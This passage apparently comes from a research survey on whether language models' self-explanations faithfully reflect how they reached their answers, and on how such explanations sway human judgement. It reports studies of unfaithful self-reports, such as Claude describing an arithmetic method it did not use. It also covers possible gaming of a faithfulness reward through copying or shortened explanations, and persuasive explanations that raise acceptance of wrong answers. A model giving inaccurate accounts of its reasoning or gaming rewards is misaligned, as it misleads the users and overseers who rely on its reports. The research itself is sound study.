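That study used only language models as observers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then guessed GPT-4's answer to the changed version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

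The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is about 14 more correct guesses. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Everyone did the phase without explanations first, so practice or a second look at the questions may have contributed to both changes.

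The researchers changed the questions in seven ways. Some changes followed fixed rules, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" For others, they used a language model to write a follow-up question. Each row in the table covers 100 predictions per phase.

| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
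| Replacing a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Making a word such as "all" stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Follow-up written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

A study using only added facts would have reported a 6-point gain, while one using only GPT-3.5's follow-ups would have reported a 2-point loss. Each row has so few predictions that chance could explain these differences, but the accuracy levels clearly depend on the type of change.

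Questions that reversed an original assumption were the hardest cases. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that the Oscars differ from pins in shape and weight and that the game would damage them. The changed question supposed that someone had altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. Removing the first reason suggests that the answer would now be yes, but the risk of damage suggests that it would still be no. An explanation that lists several reasons without ranking them is little help in predicting the new answer when only some of the reasons change.

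Sometimes the explanation led a volunteer to abandon a correct guess. Hong and Roth describe volunteers who first predicted GPT-4's answer correctly with a simple rule, such as expecting it to give the same answer again, and then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that didn't affect the answer.

Explanations raised accuracy far more for two AI judges than for the volunteers, by an average of about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1. These gains are not directly comparable with the volunteers', because the AI judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 48.8% to 69.3%, mainly because it guessed on 79.9% of questions instead of 59.1%. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 82.6% to 86.8%.

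The observers in the 18-model study predicted every case, so its gains don't have this problem. But on questions with two possible answers, the AI judges' guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, so a gain measured with AI observers may not apply to a human such as a loan officer.

### Explanations that name a change

Some explanations themselves include a prediction, such as the earlier example of approval if repayments were 35% of income. A second run with the edited input is enough to check such a prediction, without an observer.

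Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used this check on models of the time. In their example, Llama 2 70B rejects a candidate with a biology degree for a senior software job. The researchers ask it to edit the résumé by at most five words so that its answer would change, and it replaces the degree with one in computer science. When they submit the edited résumé in a new session, the model accepts the candidate. The new session is necessary because the old one contains the request for the edit, so the model could infer which answer the researchers wanted and give it.

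The Llama 2 and Mistral models passed this check consistently only on film reviews, and the Falcon models did badly on every task. Madsen and colleagues also asked the models to list the words they could not answer without, then removed those words. Llama 2 70B's lists were reliable on sentence pairs and on one set of simple reading questions, where its edits had not been. A model may therefore pass the check with one form of explanation and fail it with another on the same task.

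An edit is valid if it changes the model's answer, but a valid edit may reveal very little. Suppose the bank's model approves this applicant once her repayments fall to 39% of income. An edit to 5% is valid, but a borrower with almost no debt would obviously have a better chance of approval. An edit to 41% is invalid and could harm the applicant, who might pay off part of her debts and still be refused. Only an edit to 39% is both valid and minimal, meaning no smaller change would work.

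Checking minimality requires knowing where the model's answer changes. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) therefore used tasks small enough to test every possible input. For income, the inputs were 80 ages combined with 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each. Seven models answered every question and proposed an edit for each one. With d for the distance between two inputs as a share of the full range, x′ for the proposed edit and x* for the smallest one that works, the overshoot of a valid edit is

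d(x, x′) − d(x, x*).

| Request | Valid edits, income task | Exactly minimal edits, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Any edit that changes the answer | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| The smallest edit that changes the answer | 36.3% | 14.9% |

When not asked for small edits, the models made large ones. Edits by OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but overshot the minimum by 16% of the full range on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. When o3 was asked for the smallest edit, its successful edits overshot by only 1% or 2%, but only about 40% of its edits changed its answer. No model found the exact minimum in more than 32% of cases on any task.

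According to the paper, earlier work by Randl and colleagues (2025) found that models usually propose valid edits. That work did not measure whether the edits were minimal, and the first row of the table shows a high rate of valid edits but almost no minimal ones.

Thirty reasoning traces by a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters suggest a reason the models did so badly. The traces compared the sizes of possible edits correctly but did not address whether an edit would change the model's own answer. They often read as though some other model were making the prediction. Explicit instructions to predict its own answers raised the model's share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable answers were not the main reason for the poor results. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording.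 Arithmetic was not the main reason either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four inputs at least 98% of the time.

Results on ordinary text look better for large models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, from September 2026, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models by asking them for minimal edits to film reviews and sentence pairs. The share of valid edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The 2025 study had found no clear link with general ability.

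The tasks may explain the difference. A model can reverse a verdict on a film by replacing "excellent" with "dreadful", and almost any reader would expect that to work. Finding the smallest change to someone's age that reverses an income prediction requires locating a threshold that cannot be inferred from the text. The 2026 study also measured how much of the original text remained, which does not show whether a smaller edit would have worked. Loan decisions resemble the income task more than the film reviews, so the higher success rates on text may not apply to them.

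The wording of the request also mattered. When the models were asked to identify the reasons for their answer first and then edit the text accordingly, their edits became smaller and fell more often on the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they changed the answer less often. The bank might easily prefer these edits, which are less likely to work, because they look more precise and more human.

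A valid edit is useful even if the model found it by luck, because the bank can use it to search for the approval threshold. If the model originally refused at 43% and approval at 35% is confirmed, the bank can try 39%, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. Four runs would narrow the threshold to a range of half a percentage point, provided the model's answers are stable and change only once between 35% and 43%.

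## What a model can report about its own computation

An explanation can match a model's behaviour without using any knowledge of how that model works. Suppose the bank shows a second model the same application and the word "Decline", and asks it to explain the refusal. The second model will probably cite the debt ratio too. If its explanation predicts the first model's later decisions equally well, the bank gains nothing by asking the model that made the decision.

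People can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Philosophers call this special way of knowing one's own mental states "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It distinguishes between reports that depend on internal states hidden from outside observers and reports that the model could have inferred from public evidence. Both kinds can be correct, but only the first shows privileged access.

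### The argument against self-knowledge

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model asked to explain its answer runs again and writes a likely response to the request, without examining how it produced the answer. A real report on that process would have to refer to something like the training data, the model's weights or its activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text). Sarkar reasons that the explanation can't reflect this information if the model can't draw on it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they seem to explain. Requesting the answer and the explanation in one prompt lets each affect the other, but on this view it still doesn't connect the explanation to the process that produced the answer.

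The argument depends on that "if", because a model can reuse its internal results for the application when it writes the explanation, as described earlier. Writing the explanation token by token doesn't show whether it is true, because a model would write a true report the same way.

Still, one well-known case fits Sarkar's description closely. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. If the first path put the sum between 88 and 97, say, and the second found that it ended in 5, only 95 would fit. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

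Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do the sums without such guidance. Any other model trained on human writing would probably describe the schoolbook method too.

The researchers' tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what they showed may be an artefact of the method. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that its activations represented the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that they found no sign of.

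### A model's own explanations and another model's

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations are more useful for predicting its answers than another model's explanations. In the study of 18 models described earlier, they replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Observers from neither family then predicted the original model's answers to related questions. The table shows the normalised gain in the observers' accuracy, using the top three models in each family.

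| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

Models' own explanations helped observers more in every family, but other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the same gain. Without any explanation, observers got 275 of 1,000 predictions wrong for GPT-5.2. At that error rate, an advantage of 4.3 points would mean about 12 more correct predictions per 1,000.

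Some of the advantage may come from reasoning traces, which a model can use when it writes its own explanation. Traces can't account for the Gemma 3 result, because those models don't write them. Mayne and colleagues take that result as evidence of introspection, though Gemma 3's advantage was the smallest.

A simpler possibility is that the same learned associations, such as one between debt and default, shape both a model's decisions and its explanations. Its explanations would then fit its decisions better than another model's explanations would, even if it kept no record of how it made any of them. The other models in this comparison were also at a disadvantage, because each had explained its own answer and had not studied the behaviour of the model it was compared with.

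### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave the outsiders a better chance by training them on the behaviour they had to predict. The researchers asked models hypothetical questions about their response to a prompt, for example what its second character would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers ran the original prompt separately to see what the model did.

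Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. On new sets of tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training data did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

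In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models partly simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model could internally compute "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would give the model a kind of privileged access to what it was going to answer, but not to why. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of their long responses, such as the main character's name in a story, since a single run of the model probably can't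 simulate a whole story.

The advantage disappeared on a task closer to explanation, which was to predict whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama learned to predict this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o learned to predict it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested reports about the reasons for decisions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight ω from −100 to 100, and the character chose whichever option had the larger total

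Σ ωᵢoᵢ,

where oᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so that attributes were comparable. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

The researchers then used a fresh set of the models' choices to estimate how heavily the models weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. Those conversations did not include the earlier choices, so the models could not work out the weights from them. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights.

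| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the result in the second row, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the original models' guesses were almost useless. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. For the third row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The resulting correlations approach the highest that researchers have found for people reporting their own weights, which is about 0.80.

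The further training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set. Correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. These preferences came from the models' ordinary associations with such characters, so another model might have predicted many of the weights too, but the study did not test this.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models inspected their own decision processes. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have made it more likely to describe itself as preferring them, even if it doesn't inspect how it chooses. In that case, the reports would still be useful, but they might not be accurate for a decision process that training had not linked to a description.

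### Detecting changes to internal states

Later work has tried to rule out such indirect routes. An earlier study had found that a model could write a sentence and then report its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. *In-Context Neurofeedback* disputes this finding. It reports that a model that has written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting, and that another model can infer the temperature from the text just as accurately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar negative result for grammar. Models' statements about which sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

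In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models that "thoughts" might be injected, then added a pattern representing a concept, such as "all caps", directly to their activations. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept immediately, before it had written any text that could have provided a clue. It also described the injected concept as "overly intense", which the paper treats as a possible embellishment. A model can therefore detect something real about its own state, but it may also add invented details in the same sentence.

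*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that none of eight open-weight models, from seven families, did better than chance when asked whether something had altered their computation, even though their activations contained the information needed to answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) did find a causal link between changed activations and what a model reported, with the visible text held constant. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

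### Comparing explanations with activations

Noticing an artificial change is different from explaining an ordinary answer. Bhan and colleagues used NeuroFaith to examine explanations of ordinary answers, starting with questions that require two facts. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first recall Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. The researchers took the intermediate name from the model's explanation and looked for it in the activations that produced the answer, using a technique that translates activations into words. They counted the explanation as faithful if they found the name.

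The next table covers only questions that the models answered correctly, which was at most 22.3% of them.

| Model | Explanation gives the right intermediate name | Activations contain the right name | Activations contain the name in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

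All four models gave the right name in their explanations more often than the researchers could find it in the activations. A model may associate *Persona* directly with Sweden and bring in Bergman only when it has to explain its answer. The explanation would then be correct about the film without describing how the model reached its answer, and any model that knew the film could have written it. Alternatively, the search may have missed some names that were in the activations. Even when the search does find a name, that doesn't prove the model used it.

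For classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues used a stronger test. They took each concept that an explanation cited, gradually removed it from the model's activations, and measured the effect on the probability of the model's answer. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed that probability. For correctly classified news articles, it was 54.6% for the smallest Gemma model, 96.0% for the middle one and 74.0% for the largest. The score doesn't penalise omissions. An explanation of the loan decision that cited only the debt ratio would score 100% if the ratio had any effect, even if the choir had a larger one.

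The researchers also looked for a direction in the activations that separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. On the two-fact questions, pushing the Gemma models' activations along this direction as the models wrote made 9% to 11% of the unfaithful explanations faithful. That figure does not account for any faithful explanations that the push made worse.

### Training models to name what mattered

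Researchers can also reward a model for naming the factors that changed its answers. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One example states that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. Suppose that inserting "secretly" before "stayed" changes the answer to wanting to take credit. The training then works as follows:

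1. The researchers compare the answers with and without the insertion and record whether the answer changed.
2. They select examples so that the insertion changed the answer in half of them.
3. They give the model the altered question and its new answer, and it writes 16 explanations.
4. Software checks whether each explanation mentions the inserted word.
5. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions a word that changed the answer or omits a word that did not, and 0 otherwise.
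6. GRPO, the training method described earlier for reasoning traces, makes the rewarded explanations more likely.

An explanation that mentions "secretly" would earn 1 here, while one that repeats the story about a helpful colleague would earn 0. Most insertions have no effect, so without the equal split in the second step, a model could earn most of the reward by never mentioning the inserted word.

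For comparison, the researchers used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained separate copies of the models to reply "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The table shows the results as phi-CCT correlations, which were close to zero before training. Disclosure scores are ordinary phi-CCT scores, while detection scores use the model's yes-or-no replies in place of mentions.

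| Inserted text | Detection, Llama | Detection, Qwen | Disclosure, Llama | Disclosure, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 0.537 | 0.552 | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| A hint, such as a teacher's opinion | 0.664 | 0.607 | 0.664 | 0.607 |

The paper gives identical scores for detection and disclosure in the second row, so one pair may be a misprint. If both kinds of error were equally common, Llama's disclosure score of 0.536 in the first row would mean it correctly mentioned or omitted the word in about 77% of cases. Half the insertions changed the answer, so these scores aren't comparable with phi-CCT scores from tests in which few did.

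Learning to detect an influence did not teach the models to disclose it. When asked for explanations, the supervised models often wrote something generic, even about the kinds of influence they had learned to detect. A bank's model could therefore correctly answer "Did the choir change your decision?" but never mention the choir in its explanations.

The gains from training with rewards carried over to new datasets, with scores of up to 0.691, but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training on random words. Qwen showed no similar transfer, and neither model improved on random words after training on hints. So a bank that trained its model to disclose the influence of inserted adverbs could not rely on it to disclose the influence of an applicant's religion.

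The researchers checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model could copy large parts of the question to make sure it mentioned the right word, but the overlap between questions and explanations did not rise significantly when a mention was correct. It could also write less to avoid mentioning a harmless word, and the explanations did become shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from leaving out context that a reader would want.

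Another problem with the reward is that the researchers recorded which insertions changed the answer before training and did not update these records as the model changed. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the model's decisions may have drifted towards the old records, which would raise the score without improving disclosure. In the position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that when a model's description and behaviour disagree, such training can change either one. Suppose the bank's model writes that it refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income, but it sometimes approves such people. Training could correct the sentence, or it could make the model refuse them all. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model might satisfy a consistency test with answers too cautious to be useful, so they recommend also rewarding helpfulness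 and specificity.

Later training has transferred more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how they would behave if the input were different, using cases from investigations of their behaviour. Both then improved substantially on tests with planted hints, which the training had not included. The paper does not claim that the models have privileged access to their internal states. A model could earn these rewards, and those of Cheah and colleagues, by learning which changes usually sway models like itself. That may be enough on familiar cases for a bank that only wants accurate explanations, but such general knowledge would help least when the model decided for a reason nobody would have expected.

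## How explanations affect users' judgement

A loan officer usually reads an explanation to decide whether to accept the model's decision. The explanation can lead the officer to accept more of the model's decisions, both good and bad, to get better at telling good decisions from bad ones, or to understand how the model decides. Any of these effects can occur without the others, so researchers can't distinguish them by only asking people how much they trust an AI system.

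Two numbers separate greater acceptance from better judgement. Write r for the share of right answers that readers accept and w for the share of wrong answers they accept. An explanation that merely persuades raises both, while one that helps readers judge widens the gap between them. When half the answers are right, the share of correct judgements is

accuracy = (r + 1 − w) / 2.

### Five ways to present an answer

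*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied readers who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't check the answer. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the model had answered wrongly, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

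The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of the following: the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by another model, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the explanations and the arguments after being given the answer.

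| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The figures for wrong answers come from rearranging the accuracy formula as w = 1 + r − 2 × accuracy, where w and r are the shares of wrong and right answers that people accepted. For the trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 1.208 = 0.552, or 55.2%. The paper directly reports slightly different rates, 54.2% with no explanation and 54.0% with the trace, so it is unclear whether the trace made people accept more wrong answers.

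Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and supporting explanations persuasive but not informative. That description fits supporting explanations better than traces. People who saw the trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted wrong answers about as often. They judged as accurately as people who saw explanations for and against the answer, who rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones.

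Which is better depends on the cost of each mistake and on how often the AI is right. If the same acceptance rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, readers of the trace would judge 73% of answers correctly and readers of both sides 66%. Both would do better to accept everything. (People who knew the AI was that reliable would probably accept more answers.)

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest without an explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the supporting explanation, 43.6% for the summary, 41.9% for the trace and 40.9% for the two-sided arguments. People accepted more wrong answers with the supporting explanation than without one, but false trust fell because the number of right answers they accepted rose by a larger proportion. Palod and colleagues attribute the poor result without an explanation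 to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to conditions at random, so the other groups' knowledge should have been similarly limited.

These differences may be mostly noise. Each condition produced about 200 judgements, 100 of them about wrong answers. With samples of this size, two conditions with the same true rate would often differ by several points, and 95% of such comparisons would show a difference of 14 points or less. The largest difference in the wrong-answer column is 11 points. Judgements by the same person are also related, which probably increases the uncertainty, and the paper reports no significance tests for these results. The 15-point rise in accepting right answers with the trace is the clearest effect, though it is one of many possible comparisons. The lower acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments is promising but needs a larger study.

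Participants also said whether each text helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They found the traces least helpful, with 56.5% of responses positive, compared with 64.0% for summaries, 72.4% for two-sided arguments and 83.0% for supporting explanations. The supporting explanations were written by a model that had not produced the answer. These ratings measure how well participants felt they understood. Testing their actual understanding would require something like the prediction experiments described earlier, where volunteers' confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

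Whether people found a trace helpful still affected their judgements. When they found it helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. A confusing trace may be a useful warning that the answer is wrong, although harder problems could have produced both the confusing traces and the wrong answers.

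### When explanations help people judge

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations increase acceptance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the assistant's answer came with a one-paragraph explanation and whether it came with three links to sources. The last column in the table averages accuracy over the assistant's right and wrong answers.

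| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers, but the effect was smaller when there was also an explanation.

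Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw only the answer, compared with 27.6% if they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Kim and colleagues note that chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so most users are less inclined to follow up by default.

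Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave the country's population as around 213 million, about half the continent's total of 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally and on only three questions, so some of the gap may reflect the questions themselves.

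Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, using a task closer to the loan example. They had 320 people judge from short records whether someone earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not measurably change how accurate people's judgements were.

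Explanations helped a great deal in one study of logic questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Each condition had 20 participants.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
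|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the model alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

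Explanations did not have this effect on visual puzzles. In an experiment by the same researchers, 27 people solved puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Only the explanation raised their confidence, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

A likely reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A student's record doesn't show whether the student passed, and prose is an awkward way to check a visual pattern. Similarly, a loan officer can confirm from an application that the debt ratio is 43%, but not whether the applicant would repay.

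### Length and confidence

The length of an explanation alone can also make an answer seem more certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

People reading the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, here the chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one, was 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities separated the two considerably better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information in those probabilities about which answers to doubt.

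The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a level of certainty, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

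The wording of answers also had a strong effect, which could be useful. People gave lower ratings to answers that began with "I am not sure" than to those that began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues had told the models how certain to sound. To simulate a system whose wording reflects its internal probability, they kept only the ratings of answers where the two matched. People's confidence then tracked the models' accuracy better, although their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. A user can't reproduce this by asking a chatbot how sure it is, because stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the 18-model study described earlier.

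### Doctors and other experts

An expert might catch mistakes that a layperson would miss. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which could convince a patient even though a doctor could see that the reasoning is flawed.

In one medical experiment, explanations improved users' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and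 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed its diagnosis 30.4% of the time if it gave a step-by-step explanation, about as often as when it gave little or no explanation (25.0% to 30.6%). When it listed five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses.

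Part of the benefit came from better advice, because asking for step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4's answers as well as its explanations. The model's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with the step-by-step prompt, 75% with the plain prompt and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong, the advantage of step-by-step explanations disappeared, but this also removed many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

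Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was also correct and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. This result counts against the researchers' belief that the written reasoning let radiologists check the diagnosis. The radiologists may have judged the diagnosis against the scan without relying much on the reasoning.

Other medical studies are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In another, by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians both trusted wrong outputs and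 distrusted right ones. They made these mistakes more often with a model that only reasoned than with one that also used tools and whose work they could verify.

### What a user can do

One option, similar to what Ajwani and colleagues recommended, is to ask the model for the case against the answer. The direct evidence comes from Palod and colleagues' experiment, where people in the two-sided condition accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the difference could be due to chance.

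A small study by Kim and colleagues found little benefit from follow-up prompts in ordinary conversation. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using prompts such as a request to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong answer in the other three. They could choose from many prompts, so the study doesn't show how well that request works.

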